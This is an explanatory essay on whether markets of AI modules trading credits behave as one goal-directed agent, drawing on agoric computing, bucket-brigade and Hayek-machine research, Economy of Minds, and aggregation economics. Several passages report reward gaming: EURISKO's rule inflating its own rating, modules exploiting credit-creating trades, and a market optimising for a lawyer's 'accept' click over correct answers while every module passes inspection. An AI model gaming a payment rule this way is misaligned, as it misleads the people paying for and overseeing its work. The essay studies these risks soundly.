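# Does a Market of AI Modules Behave as One Goal-Directed Agent?

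## What a market of AI modules is, and three ways it could count as one agent

A market of AI modules is an AI system whose parts buy and sell work among themselves, with no central program assigning tasks. Each part finds work it can do, bids for it, and stays in the system only if its earnings cover its costs. Researchers have built such systems since the 1980s, first out of small hand-written rules and lately out of large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent system in which a language-model module buys a half-finished task from the module before it, works on it, and sells it on.

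How to evaluate a market of AI modules depends on whether it is one agent. An evaluator can ask what goal a single agent pursues and whether its users want that goal. If the market isn't one agent, it has no single goal to ask about, so the evaluator has to examine the modules and the rules they trade under.

### Agoric computing

Mark S. Miller and K. Eric Drexler gave the idea a full early statement in three 1988 papers. *Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) proposed agoric systems, named after the *agora*, the Greek meeting and market place. These systems are made up of software objects, which can be anything from a few lines of code to a large running database. Objects cannot read or tamper with one another's contents. The owners of processors and storage charge each object for the computing it uses, and the object passes the cost on to whomever it serves, perhaps adding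 a royalty. The user ultimately pays.

*Incentive Engineering* (Drexler and Miller, 1988) describes the two basic charges that software objects would pay, for processor time and for storage. Objects bid for each slice of processor time, so an urgent job can bid more. A program that isn't running can't raise its own bid, so bids rise automatically while a program waits. Objects pay rent for storage. An object that others rely on charges them a retainer and uses the proceeds to pay its landlord, which evicts any object that can't pay. Eviction clears out useless data, including a case that ordinary clean-up methods handle badly: a ring of objects spread over several companies' machines, each pointing to the next and none useful to anyone. The ring has no outside income, so it eventually can't pay its rent and is evicted. Only a "well-funded object", typically one that represents a human user,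 can keep other objects in storage for as long as it is willing to pay.

Miller and Drexler expected such a market to produce sensible results because each price summarizes a great deal of information about the rest of the system. The price of an input reflects how much others want it, so a producer whose product sells for more than its inputs cost is adding value as the rest of the system measures it. The producer needs only those prices to apply this rule. In their example, a program must decide whether to store a result or recompute it for each request. It should store the result whenever storage costs less than the rate of requests times the cost of recomputing. With four requests an hour and a recomputing cost of three credits, storage is worth up to twelve credits an hour. If demand elsewhere pushes the rent to fifteen, the program deletes the result and frees the space, without needing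 information about who wanted the space or why.

The argument comes from economics. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) held that no one person ever has all the facts an economy must use, because they are scattered among people who each know a little about their own circumstances. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users everywhere save tin, though hardly any of them know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. Hayek wrote that a single mind with all the information might have reached the same outcome. His comparison concerns only the outcome, and he was explicit that no member of the market surveys the whole field.

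Miller and Drexler were arguing for a design and had few working systems to cite. They pointed to laboratory markets in which people trading abstract tokens by simple bids soon reached the prices that theory predicts, and to similar results with simple trading programs. They granted that analogy alone could not prove that simple software would succeed. Within a few years, Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992) built *Spawn*, a working market that used idle time on networked workstations. Markets whose modules do the problem-solving itself belong to a related line of work. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) traces that work from John Holland's rule-based learning systems through Eric Baum's "Hayek machine" to current designs.

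Miller and Drexler expected small objects to band together into "firms", with simple rules for splitting the income, rather than trade over every small job. Each sale requires bookkeeping and haggling, and for small jobs that overhead far outweighs the benefit. A computational market would then consist of "islands of central direction in a sea of trade". Such a market could contain several agents, each larger than a module, without being an agent itself.

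### Modules, credits, payers and payment rules

One example is a system that answers questions about long contracts. A law office asks it by what date a client must give notice to end a lease. A reader module picks out the relevant clauses from eighty pages, and a solver module works out the date from them. A checker module then compares the date with the clauses and sends the answer back.

Each of these is a *module*, a part of an AI system that decides for itself when to act and holds its own balance of credits. *Credits* are the modules' shared currency for bids and payments. When several readers compete for the same job, the highest bidder gets it. Under the most common scheme, bucket-brigade payment, each winner pays its bid to the module that acted just before it. If a reader's excerpts aren't useful, later modules bid little for them, and the reader runs down its balance and drops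 out. Together the modules form a *price-coordinated system*, in which bids and payments, rather than a central planner, determine which module acts and what it receives.

The law office is the *payer*. It puts credits into the market from outside and gets results in return. Its *payment rule* is the condition for releasing the credits. For example, it might release ten credits whenever the lawyer clicks "accept". The office wants the right date. An accepted date is usually right, but a lawyer in a hurry will sometimes accept a confident wrong answer, and the modules earn just as much for it.

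Payment rules vary widely. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that pays modules based on a score the task itself supplies, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. In *Diagon* (2026), a test market where language-model agents post jobs and bid for them, the agent that posted the job reviews the finished work and chooses to pay between half and all of the winning bid. Anything that sways the reviewer therefore changes the payment, whether or not it improves the work. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest replacing the fixed reward with a class of "consumers" who bid for the results they want. Such a system has many payers, who may want different things.

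### Three standards for calling the whole one agent

A system's skill at solving problems does not show whether it is an agent. In *Comparative Ecology*, Miller and Drexler (1988) imagine someone passing problems and rewards through a window into a box, which might hold algae and fish, one intelligent person, or an entire industrial civilization. The civilization would solve by far the widest range of problems, so by that measure it is the most intelligent. Yet in *Markets and Computation* they write of both human societies and agoric systems that "the system as a whole will typically have no goals". Intelligence in their sense is the ability to reach goals that somebody else sets.

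People who call a group or a machine "an agent" tend to mean one of three things.

- **One utility function.** A utility function ranks outcomes by numbers. A system meets this standard if some such ranking exists on which it always takes the available outcome with the highest number. Economists have theorems about when many choosers add up to one in this way.
- **Goal-directedness.** The system changes its means when circumstances change, and so keeps reaching the same end.
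- **Judgement as a unit.** The system arrives at positions that belong to the whole, and others can hold it to them: they can point out that it said otherwise last month and expect it either to stand by what it said or to withdraw it. This is the standard that philosophers of group agency care about most.

A thermostat easily meets the utility standard. If we assign a room at 20°C a higher number than a colder or hotter one, every switch of the furnace fits those numbers. But if an observer may choose the outcomes and the numbers after watching the behaviour, almost anything fits, including a stone described as preferring to lie still, so a serious test has to fix the list of outcomes beforehand. The thermostat barely meets the goal-directedness standard. If someone opens a window, the furnace runs longer and the room stays warm. But if someone unplugs the furnace, the thermostat keeps closing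 the same switch, even with a working electric heater idle beside it. The thermostat fails the judgement standard because it can't respond to argument. When it reads five degrees too high, an engineer has to recalibrate it.

A committee can do the reverse, forming judgements as a unit while making choices that fit no single ranking. Suppose three members must choose a site for a library by majority vote. One ranks the sites north, south, east; another south, east, north; the last east, north, south. Two of the three prefer north to south, two prefer south to east, and two prefer east to north. No utility function can represent these majority preferences, because it would have to give north a higher number than south, south a higher number than east, and east a higher number than north. The committee still records its decision and publishes reasons as one body, and a resident can quote last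 month's minutes to it and demand an explanation.

Companies often meet the two standards besides the utility standard. If a delivery firm's usual road floods, it will send its vans another way or put the parcels on a train. It signs contracts, and a court will hold it to them. But one of its depots may pay $50 to save an hour of driving while another refuses to pay $20 for the same saving. If an hour and a dollar are worth the same to the firm at both depots, no single ranking fits its choices. Most people would still call the firm an agent, which suggests that failing the utility standard doesn't always rule out agency, at least where the inconsistency is local and someone could correct it.

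The three standards call for quite different evidence about the contract system. To apply the utility standard, a tester would offer the whole system choices among outcomes listed in advance, such as faster answers or more thorough ones, and look for cycles like the committee's. To apply the goal-directed standard, she would remove the best reader, or feed in leases in a strange format, and see whether the system still produced the right dates by some other route. To apply the judgement standard, she would look for a position that belongs to the system as a whole rather than to whichever module produced the last output. For example, if the checker sent out one date on Monday and another on Tuesday, she would see whether anything in the system registered the conflict and resolved it.

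### Three rival answers

One answer is that **the market has a goal of its own**. On this view, trading steers the whole system towards some end, which need not be the payer's or any module's. Hayek's tin example makes this view appealing, because thousands of tin users adjust as if to one plan that nobody drew up. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh use "market-based agent" for a learning system that picks its actions through an internal market. That term is weak evidence by itself, because in their field an agent is anything that turns observations into actions, including a thermostat. Miller and Drexler say that the whole has no goals, but they were writing about open systems that serve many owners with different purposes, and their remark doesn't obviously apply to a closed system with a single payer. It would be evidence of the market's own goal if the system kept reaching some end after the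 payer had stopped rewarding that end.

Another answer is that **the currency holds the modules to the payer's goal**. Miller and Drexler's case for it starts from EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that rated its own rules for "interestingness" and gave the better-rated ones more resources. One rule reached the top rating by listing itself as a creator of whatever other rules the program found interesting. Issuing a rating used up no resources, so a worthless rule could still rise. Their remedy was a currency that no module can create. A group of modules can then gain credits only from someone outside the group, and modules that only reward one another go bankrupt. *Comparative Ecology* argues that if outsiders control the inflow, the modules that survive will be those good at "meeting the criteria for funds allocation". Those criteria are the payment rule, and the argument does not show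 that they are also the payer's goal.

The experimental support has a similar limit. Qi and colleagues started with weak planner, executor and verifier modules and let them trade. On a set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 15.9% to 57.0%, compared with 51.9% for a single unrestricted copy of the same language model. But 57.0% is the best run, and the average reported elsewhere in the paper is 43.9%, which is below the single model. The payment rule in mathematics also rewards correct answers, which are very nearly what the payer wants, so the result is weak evidence about cases where the two differ. This answer also has theoretical support from a proof that, under certain auction rules, a module's pursuit of profit aligns with the best policy for the whole, but Gemp and colleagues warn that the guarantee no longer holds if its assumptions fail.

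The remaining answer is that **the division of work hides misalignment**: the system works towards something other than what its payer wants, and inspecting any single module doesn't reveal this. Suppose the reader module's job is to extract every clause that mentions notice. It does this correctly but leaves out a side letter that shortens the lease without using the word. The solver computes the correct date from the excerpt it receives, and the checker confirms that the date matches the excerpt. An auditor who tests each module against its own job finds nothing wrong, yet the office has paid for the answer and the client misses the deadline. If side letters also slow the work and make lawyers hesitate before clicking "accept", a reader module that finds them might well earn less than one that doesn't.

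The closest published argument is about safety work in general. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that human-level general ability may first appear in groups of less capable agents with complementary skills, so evaluating and aligning agents one at a time is not enough. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that trade at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight, which would make a fault spread over many transactions even harder to find. Both papers recommend well-designed markets as part of the remedy, and neither blames markets for the problem. *Distributional AGI Safety* also recommends auditing, reputation records and oversight. Evidence for this answer would be a system that keeps going wrong in the same direction even though each of its modules passes inspection.

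## Tracing how credits move and what they reward

All three answers depend on what earns a module its credits. An evaluator can look this up in the ledger of auctions and payments that a price-coordinated system keeps. For each job, the ledger lists which modules acted, what each one paid and to whom, and what brought credits into the system from outside.

### One job, entry by entry

For the law office's question about the lease, the office releases 10 credits when a lawyer accepts the answer. The reader bids 2 to win the right to act first, the solver wins the next auction with 5, and the checker wins the last with 8. Each winner pays its bid to the module that acted just before it. No module acted before the reader, so it pays the *house*, an account owned by the system's operator.

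| Module | Pays | Receives | Gain if the lawyer accepts | Gain if the lawyer rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 2 to the house | 5 from the solver | 3 | 3 |
| Solver | 5 to the reader | 8 from the checker | 3 | 3 |
| Checker | 8 to the solver | 10 from the office, if accepted | 2 | −8 |
| All three together | 2 to the house | 10 from the office, if accepted | 8 | −2 |

The solver's payment of 5 credits is also another module's income, as is the checker's payment of 8, so both cancel in the bottom row. That leaves the 10 credits that came in minus the 2 that went out. The same sum works for any group of modules. For example, the solver and checker together take in 10 and pay 5 to the reader, so they gain 5.

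The bottom row best shows what the system rewards. The modules' combined credits grow only when the office pays, so the system as a whole earns credits for whatever triggers that payment. The split among the modules is less informative. If a rival forces the solver's winning bid up from 5 to 7, the reader gains 5 and the solver gains 1, but the total is still 8 and the modules' work hasn't changed.

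The last column shows that the checker initially bears the whole loss from a failure. With a bid of 8, it breaks even only if lawyers accept 80% of its answers. If they accept 70%, it loses 1 credit per job on average and eventually runs out. A new checker that bids 6 can survive, but the solver then receives 6 for its work instead of 8, and its gain falls from 3 to 1. If the solver's bad dates caused the rejections, the solver now earns less because of them, but only after a checker has run out of credits. If the reader caused them, the loss still has to pass from the solver back to the reader.

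### Holland's bucket brigade

Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, designed these backward payments to solve the credit assignment problem, in which a learning system has to work out which early steps in a long series made its final success possible. Holland's modules were simple rules that read messages and post new ones. Each rule has a strength, a number that works like a balance of credits. Its bid is a fixed fraction of its strength, multiplied by how specific its condition is. A winning rule splits its bid equally among the rules whose messages triggered it, then collects from the rules that respond to its own message. Holland compared each rule to a "middleman" who survives by selling for at least as much as he pays.

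Suppose three rules always fire in order, and the last one earns a payoff of 10. Each starts with a strength of 8 and bids an eighth of its strength. On the first run, the last rule pays 1 and receives 10, so its strength rises to 17. The other two pay 1 and receive 1. On the second run, the last rule bids about 2.1, which goes to the middle rule. The opening rule gains nothing until the third run, when the middle rule's bid rises. Credit therefore moves back one step per run, and a rule that acts twenty steps before the payoff needs about twenty runs to gain from it. Holland's remedy was a general rule that stays active for a whole plan, such as "going home". Because this rule is active at both the start and the payoff, it can pass credit to the opening rule on the next run.

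A rule's strength stops changing once its bid equals its income. In the example, that happens when all three rules bid 10 and none makes a profit. In a settled market, a bid is therefore an estimate of the income a step will bring in, and large, steady profits in a ledger suggest weak competition.

Holland also considered a parasite, a rule that sends the message a richer rule responds to but doesn't do the work the richer rule needs. The parasite pays its bid every time it acts, but it often receives nothing because the richer rule often can't act afterwards. It loses strength until it no longer wins.

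He expected the bidding to produce general rules with exceptions layered on top. An exception has a more specific condition, so it outbids the general rule where both apply and keeps that rule from losing credit on a mistake. The evidence for this was mixed. Wilson tested a simplified version of the system in *Bid Competition and Specificity Reconsidered* and found that competitive bidding neither improved performance nor encouraged layers of exceptions, though he cautioned that the standard system might behave differently.

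### The Hayek machine

In Holland's design, every rule active when a payoff arrives gets an equal share. The lease system would therefore split the office's 10 credits among all modules active when the lawyer clicked "accept", including any that had done nothing or had made the answer worse. Baum and Durdanovic (2000) argue in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* that this kind of unclear ownership kept Holland's systems from linking many rules into long solutions.

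The Hayek machine auctions the whole task to one module at a time. Only the owner may act on it, sell it or collect the reward. Each module simulates running its program on the current state and produces a number that serves as its estimate of the resulting state's value. It bids that number or its whole balance, whichever is smaller. The highest bidder pays the previous owner and acts. Every module also pays a small tax on the computing it uses. Once a module holds more than ten times the standard starting sum, it creates a mutated copy of itself, funds the copy from its own balance, and typically takes about a tenth of the copy's profits. The system removes any module whose balance falls below its starting sum and returns the remaining balance to the module that created it.

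These rules conserve credits in every trade, a condition Miller and Drexler also set. If all trades are voluntary and profitable as well, a newcomer can earn credits only by raising the total the system collects from outside.

Baum and Durdanovic tested the machine on a block-stacking puzzle. The system must copy the colour order of one stack onto another by moving one block at a time, and it gets a reward only if the copy is complete when it declares itself done. Starting from random programs, the best run solved almost 90% of puzzles with 200-block stacks. Competing methods solved stacks of at most 8 blocks. But the researchers had supplied a function that counts correctly placed blocks, and without it the machine reached stacks of about 50. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) describes an earlier version that needed rewards for partial progress as well.

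The modules in the successful runs fell into three groups. "Cleaners" removed wrong blocks, "stackers" added right ones, and "closers" declared the puzzle done. Their bids, and so the price of the task, rose with the number of correct blocks. The modules began solving puzzles effectively at about the time the first and last bids in a puzzle diverged. An auditor can therefore compare early and late bids on a job. If they are about the same, prices carry little information about progress.

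Other experiments deliberately broke the market's rules. In one, some trades created credits from nothing, and the modules evolved to exploit this instead of solving hard puzzles. In another, a module's chance of winning was proportional to its bid, so the highest bidder didn't always win. Those runs never got past six blocks.

### Second prices and credits from nowhere

Neither Holland nor Baum proved that such bidding leads to the best joint result. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues proved a version of this in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020) by changing the auction. They define a module's value at a given point as the total reward the system can expect if that module acts now and the best module acts at every later step. If every module bids its value, the highest bidder is always the right one to act.

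To encourage such bids they used a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. In a single sale of this kind, bidding one's true value is the best strategy whatever the others do. A chain of sales is harder, because what a task is worth to one module depends on what the next will bid. The winner's gain is then

> reward now + (discounted) highest bid at the next step − second-highest bid at this step.

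This formula can create credits. Suppose a rival checker bids 6 in the lease example. The winning checker still bids 8, so the solver receives 8, but the checker pays only 6. The three modules now gain 3, 3 and 4, a total of 10, which is 2 more than the 8 net credits that came in from outside. The checker could bid 50 at no extra cost, and the solver would receive 50 for the same work. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

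The paper solves this by giving every module a clone with the same abilities. The two value the task equally, so when both bid their value, the second-highest bid equals the highest, and the winner pays exactly what the seller receives. The paper's main theorem is that every module bidding its true value is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no module can gain by changing only its own bid. In that equilibrium, the system acts as a single planner maximizing total reward would, which is why the paper treats the whole society as an agent.

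The theorem does not guarantee that learning will reach that equilibrium, and worse equilibria can exist. In the paper's example, one module values a task at 1 and bids 100, while a better module values it at 2 and bids 0. The worse module wins and pays nothing. The better one would have to pay 100 to take over, so neither gains by changing its bid. Clones make this less likely because a module that overbids has a close rival.

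Experiments support the need for sellers to receive exactly what buyers pay. In one, the system had 20 steps to walk along a row of positions to a reward of 0.8 at the far end. It failed to find the best route without clones, and with them it learned fastest when the two amounts were equal. When the seller received more than the buyer paid, the module for stepping left outbid the module for stepping right, though only steps to the right led to the reward. In a harder test, modules each rotated or shifted a picture of a handwritten digit until a fixed classifier could read it, and the system earned an average of 0.933 out of a possible 1.

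### Economy of Minds

Qi and colleagues brought these ideas to language models in 2026. All the modules in Economy of Minds are copies of one model whose weights never change. They differ only in their prompts, their bids and their balances. Training works as follows:

1. Each module has a wake-up condition, a prompt that asks the model whether the module should act on the task as it now stands.
2. Among the modules that wake, the one with the highest bid wins and acts.
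3. The winner pays its bid to the module that acted before it, or to the house if it is the first.
4. When the task ends, the last module to act receives the reward.
5. At intervals, every module pays rent.
6. Modules that run out of credits go bankrupt and leave.
7. New modules take their place. Some are mutated copies of the richest module ("exploitation"), and others are amended versions of failed ones ("exploration").

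A module's bid never changes. A new module bids just above the highest bid among the other modules awake at its first auction, which guarantees it one trial. Qi and colleagues also tried bids chosen by the language model and bids proportional to wealth, but fixed bids worked best.

The Hayek machine takes a new module's starting balance from its parent, but the published procedure for Economy of Minds shows no such deduction, so each new module may add credits from outside. If a module goes bankrupt during a training task, the Economy of Minds procedure removes it, erases the survivors' losses by resetting them to their earlier balances, and runs the task again. No credits move during testing. Bids still determine which module acts, but only as a fixed order of priority, so the test scores measure the modules and priorities that the market produced during training.

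**Mathematics.** The researchers trained planner, executor and verifier modules on 100 competition problems, 20 from each of five difficulty levels, starting with the easiest. Each module used Llama-3.1-8B and could write only 64 to 256 tokens at a time, roughly a few sentences to a couple of paragraphs. Training greatly improved their results, but their mean was 43.9%, and only their best run beat the 51.9% scored by a single copy of the model without those limits. The 51.9% is a published figure, and the researchers did not rerun the single copy under the same conditions.

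Changing the economy's settings had modest effects on the mean, which was 41.8% with ten times the rent, 39.0% with a fifth of the reward, and 40.9% with four times the reward. The order of the problems mattered more. Training from hard to easy finished at about 47%, compared with about 57% for the usual order.

**Finance.** Here the modules answered questions about company filings, and each specialist had only one of four tools. After 30 training questions, accuracy on 20 test questions had risen from 45% to 60%. A single module with every tool scored 45%, and a group of modules that debated without a market scored 50%. With 20 test questions, each one is worth five points, so the lead over the debating group is two questions. The researchers then removed parts of the system:

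| Version | Mean accuracy | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Without the auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Without exploitation | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| Without exploration | 26.0% | 40.0% |
| Single module with all tools | 45.0% | 45.0% |

Qi and colleagues take these results as evidence that the economic rules produce the gains, but the table supports this more strongly for some rules than for others. Removing the auction lowered scores by 4.5 points on average, less than one question. Removing exploration lowered them by 26.5 points, leaving the system well below the untrained population's starting score. Most of the benefit seems to come from replacing failed modules with corrected ones, which a designer could also do without a market.

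In a separate finance test, the researchers added a module with access to all the tools to see if it would take over the market. The number of copies of this module rose briefly, then fell back to one, while two families of specialists grew to between five and eight modules each.

**Accelerator design.** The system arranged calculations on a chip for 24 steps of an image-recognition network. The score was energy used multiplied by time taken, so lower is better. Economy of Minds averaged 39.3, a single module using the same language model averaged 43.1, and an established specialist method called DOSA averaged 80.2. Most of the improvement over DOSA therefore came from using a language model, and the market lowered the score by about another 9%. Modules earned a reward only when they beat the previous record on a step, and the balances closely followed that rule. Families of modules that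 kept setting records accumulated credits and multiplied, while several that added nothing could not cover their rent.

The market also outperformed its competitors on the two remaining tests. On research-level science questions, it averaged 8.5%, against 1.8% for a competing self-improving system. On a program for sending data between cloud regions, it cut the cost from about $1,035 to $673 on average and $657 at best. A rival system that evolves programs reached $930, and repeated sampling from many modules without market selection reached $999.

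These economies were small, with 10 to 17 modules, according to John (2026) in *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, an article for the Harvard institute where some of the researchers work. He adds that the team still plans to compare the market with single models on equal computing budgets, so some of the market's advantage could come from using more computing.

### How close the market comes to a central coordinator

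Qi and colleagues also prove a bound on *regret*, the reward that the market loses compared with a central coordinator who always picks the best module available. The proof assumes that every bid is within some error β of the module's true value, as Chang and colleagues define it. The best module's value is at most its bid plus β, the winner bid at least as much as the best module, and the winner's value is at least its bid minus β. So the winner's value is at most 2β below the best module's.

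That loss can recur at every step. In a three-step job like the lease question, the total regret is at most 6β if later rewards aren't discounted. If bids are accurate to within half a credit, the market loses at most 3 of the 10 credits. The paper then assumes that the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of jobs done. If the error starts at 1 credit, the average regret is at most 1.2 credits per job after 100 jobs and 0.12 after 10,000.

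The mathematics is sound, but the result depends heavily on the assumption, and Economy of Minds does not obviously satisfy it. A newcomer bids slightly more than its strongest rival, regardless of its own ability. If the checker's job goes for 8 credits and a useless checker enters at 8.1, the error is 8.1 and the bound on that job is 48.6 credits, which is too loose to be useful when the job pays 10. Bankruptcy eventually removes such modules, and another theorem in the paper shows that surviving bids approach value under certain conditions.

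Even then, some error remains. A reader might be worth 4 credits on an eighty-page lease and 1 on a two-page letter, but it makes the same bid for both. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that each bid averages over the jobs a module wins, that rent pushes bids slightly below value, and that the newcomer's premium limits how precise bids can become. These errors need not shrink as the market handles more jobs, so the market could keep differing from the coordinator by a steady amount.

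The coordinator in this comparison maximizes the reward, which in the lease system means accepted answers. A market with no regret would get lawyers to click "accept" as often as that coordinator would.

### What the entries can't distinguish

The lease ledger shows that credits come in only through acceptance, which brings in 10, and that a module prospers if later modules will pay for what it passes on. An auditor can confirm this by checking every entry that crosses the boundary between the modules and the outside, including starting balances, rent and any gap between what a buyer pays and a seller receives. If credits enter at some other point, the modules may be earning them for something the office never intended to reward.

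But the ledger doesn't show whether an accepted date was right or whether the whole system has a goal. Two versions of the system could answer a thousand questions with the same bids and the same gains of 3, 3 and 2, and their ledgers would stay identical as long as the reader worked. If the reader started returning blank pages, one version would still run the reader, the solver and the checker in that order, while the other would bring in a different reader or have the solver search the lease itself.

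## Testing whether the system's choices fit one set of preferences

A ledger records what a system bought, but the utility standard also covers what it would have bought in other circumstances. An evaluator can investigate this by offering two copies of the system the same goods at the same prices. The copies have the same total credits and differ only in how their modules divide them. If the system chooses by one utility function over the goods, both copies should buy the same basket.

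### Two modules that spend differently

Suppose the modules buy compute (processor time) and data, each at 1 credit per unit. Module A spends two thirds of its credits on compute and one third on data. Module B does the reverse.

| Copy | A buys | B buys | System total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-rich: A holds 90, B holds 30 | 60 compute, 30 data | 10 compute, 20 data | 70 compute, 50 data |
| B-rich: A holds 30, B holds 90 | 20 compute, 10 data | 30 compute, 60 data | 50 compute, 70 data |

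Prices and total wealth are the same in both copies, but the modules' combined basket differs. Each module is consistent on its own, because A always buys the basket that maximizes compute × compute × data, and B always buys the one that maximizes compute × data × data. The combined basket changes because credits have moved from A, which favours compute, to B, which favours data.

A single chooser could still produce both baskets if it liked them equally well. To rule this out, the evaluator can change the B-rich copy's prices to 0.9 for compute and 1.1 for data, so that it buys about 55.6 compute and 63.6 data. Each copy has 120 credits. The A-rich copy could have bought that basket for 119.2, and the B-rich copy could have bought the A-rich copy's 70 compute and 50 data for 118. Each would have had credits left over. A single chooser that always wants more of both goods would therefore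 have to prefer each basket to the other, and no utility function can represent that. The system violates the weak axiom of revealed preference.

Language-model modules may also behave differently from one run to the next, so the evaluator needs many runs of each copy before she can attribute a difference in behavior to the balances. If the operator won't let her edit balances, she can search the ledger for two dates when prices and total credits were similar but the credits were divided differently among the modules.

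### When the division of credits doesn't matter

Chiappori and Ekeland (2011), in *New Developments in Aggregation Economics*, trace the basic condition to work by Antonelli in 1886. A group's total purchases depend only on its total income if moving a dollar from one member to another never changes what the group buys. Gorman developed the condition in 1953. If *p* stands for prices, *y₁* for the first member's income and *D₁* for what that member buys, it requires a single function *D* such that

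> D(p, y₁ + y₂ + …) = D₁(p, y₁) + D₂(p, y₂) + …

for every division of the income. This holds only if each member spends an extra dollar in the same way however rich it is, and all members spend that dollar alike. When it holds, the group's purchases fit a utility function.

How each module spends an extra credit doesn't depend on its wealth, but module A buys a third of a unit more compute with that credit than module B does. Moving 60 credits from B to A therefore raises the system's purchases of compute by 20 units. Human households don't meet the condition either, and Chiappori and Ekeland report strong evidence against it from surveys of consumer spending. Economists have found looser versions of the condition, in which total purchases may also depend on a measure of inequality, but these still require the members to have similar tastes.

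The condition covers every possible division of income, so a system whose division stays fixed can fit one set of preferences without meeting it. If A always held three quarters of the credits, the system would always spend 7/12 of its wealth on compute and 5/12 on data. A single chooser who spent in those proportions would match it exactly, even though A and B have different preferences. But a market of modules moves credits to the modules that earn them, so the shares are unlikely to stay fixed for long. A utility function that an evaluator fits to the system's choices could therefore stop matching them within months, even if no module has changed.

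### What survives when purchases are added up

Gorman's condition is strict. In the early 1970s, Sonnenschein asked whether a weaker kind of order survives when it fails, and he, Mantel and Debreu found that very little order remains.

Their results concern traders who start with goods rather than credits. A trader's *excess demand* is what it wants to hold minus what it already has, so a negative number means that it wants to sell. Adding these amounts across traders gives the excess demand of the whole market. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, lists three properties that carry over from the individual traders to the total:

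- Small changes in prices cause only small changes in excess demand.
- The goods that traders want to buy cost exactly as much as the goods they want to sell are worth.
- Doubling every price changes nothing, because only relative prices matter.

Debreu proved that no other property has to carry over. For any pattern of excess demand with these three properties, however erratic, there is a set of traders with ordinary, consistent preferences whose trades add up to that pattern at all prices above some small minimum. The set needs only as many traders as there are goods. Mantel showed that the result holds even if each trader divides its wealth in the same proportions whether it is rich or poor, as A and B do. Total excess demand can therefore break the weak axiom, and a market can have several sets of prices at which supply equals demand, some of them unstable.

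Kirman and Koch showed in 1986 that the result still holds when all traders have identical preferences and almost equal incomes. This matters for systems such as Economy of Minds, whose modules are all copies of one language model. Even if the copies had identical preferences, their combined purchases might not fit one utility function once their balances differed. The purchases would fit one if the traders also divided their spending in the same proportions at every level of wealth, because Gorman's condition would then hold.

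These theorems show what is possible with suitably chosen traders, but they don't imply that a typical market behaves erratically. Differences among modules can even make total demand smoother. Suppose each module switches suddenly from one supplier to another at some price. Total demand jumps if they all switch at the same price, but changes smoothly if they switch at many different prices. Kirman describes a result by Grandmont in which very widely spread preferences produce well-behaved total demand, even if the individual buyers aren't rational beyond staying within their budgets. In the extreme case, total demand is exactly what a single imagined buyer would choose, though Kirman adds that this buyer doesn't represent the actual buyers in any meaningful way. A system could therefore pass the basket test because its modules' differences happen to average out.

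### What a fitted chooser can get wrong

Kirman objected that economists who modeled a whole country's consumers as one person, called a representative agent, had no plausible formal justification for doing so. The theorems above are his main evidence. His other objections apply even where a representative agent fits the data.

A representative agent fitted before a rule change may no longer match the group afterwards, because the change affects members differently. Kirman cites a model of limits on borrowing to buy shares. The limits bind only some investors, so the representative investor after the change differs from the one before it. In a market of modules, higher rent on storage would hurt modules that keep large files and shift credits to the others, which would change the system's apparent preferences.

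Even when one set of preferences fits the system's choices, it may not reflect what the modules prefer. In 1984, Jerison constructed an example with two people who each receive a fixed share of total income. Their combined choices match those of a single "representative agent", yet that agent prefers situation *a* to situation *b* while both people prefer *b* to *a*. An evaluator can use such an agent to predict the modules' purchases, but not to work out which arrangement they would accept. Given a vote, all the modules might reject a price change that the fitted utility function ranks as an improvement.

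Kirman's remaining objection is about testing. An evaluator who fits a single chooser assumes both that one exists and that it has a particular form, such as a fixed degree of caution. If the prediction fails, either assumption could be wrong. Simple buyers can also produce complicated total demand, so a modeller who assumes one chooser may have to give it strange behaviour. For example, a system may respond to a price change over many steps only because its modules respond at different speeds, but the modeller may have to explain this by giving the single chooser a long memory.

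### Jackson and Yariv's stricter requirement

Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, ask for more than matching purchases. Their representative agent must have the same type of utility function as the members, and its utility from the average allocation must equal the weighted average of the members' utilities:

> λ₁V(x₁; a₁) + … + λₙV(xₙ; aₙ) = V(λ₁x₁ + … + λₙxₙ; ā)

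Here *xᵢ* is what member *i* receives and *λᵢ* is that member's weight, with the weights adding up to one. The number *aᵢ* describes a trait such as patience or caution, and *ā* is the representative's version of that trait. The equation must hold for every possible allocation. They prove that it can do so only if

> V(x; a) = c·x + h(a)

with the same *c* for everyone. Each extra unit must add the same amount of utility, no matter who receives it or how much they already have. The trait can add only a constant, which has no effect on choices.

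Curved utilities fail because the average holding does not determine average utility. Suppose two modules have equal weights, and each one's utility is the square root of its credits. If one holds 100 credits and the other holds none, their average utility is 5. If each holds 50, it is about 7.1. The average holding is 50 in both cases, so no function of it can give both answers. The modules are identical, so the problem comes only from the curve. If utility equalled credits, average utility would be 50 both times.

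A system can fail Jackson and Yariv's condition and still pass the basket test. When A always holds three quarters of the credits, the system buys what a single chooser would buy, even though A and B both have curved utilities. The condition is harder to meet because it covers allocations that the market would never produce. Their theorem therefore gives a strong reason not to judge the modules' combined welfare from the system's totals, but weaker evidence about whether the system's choices fit some utility function.

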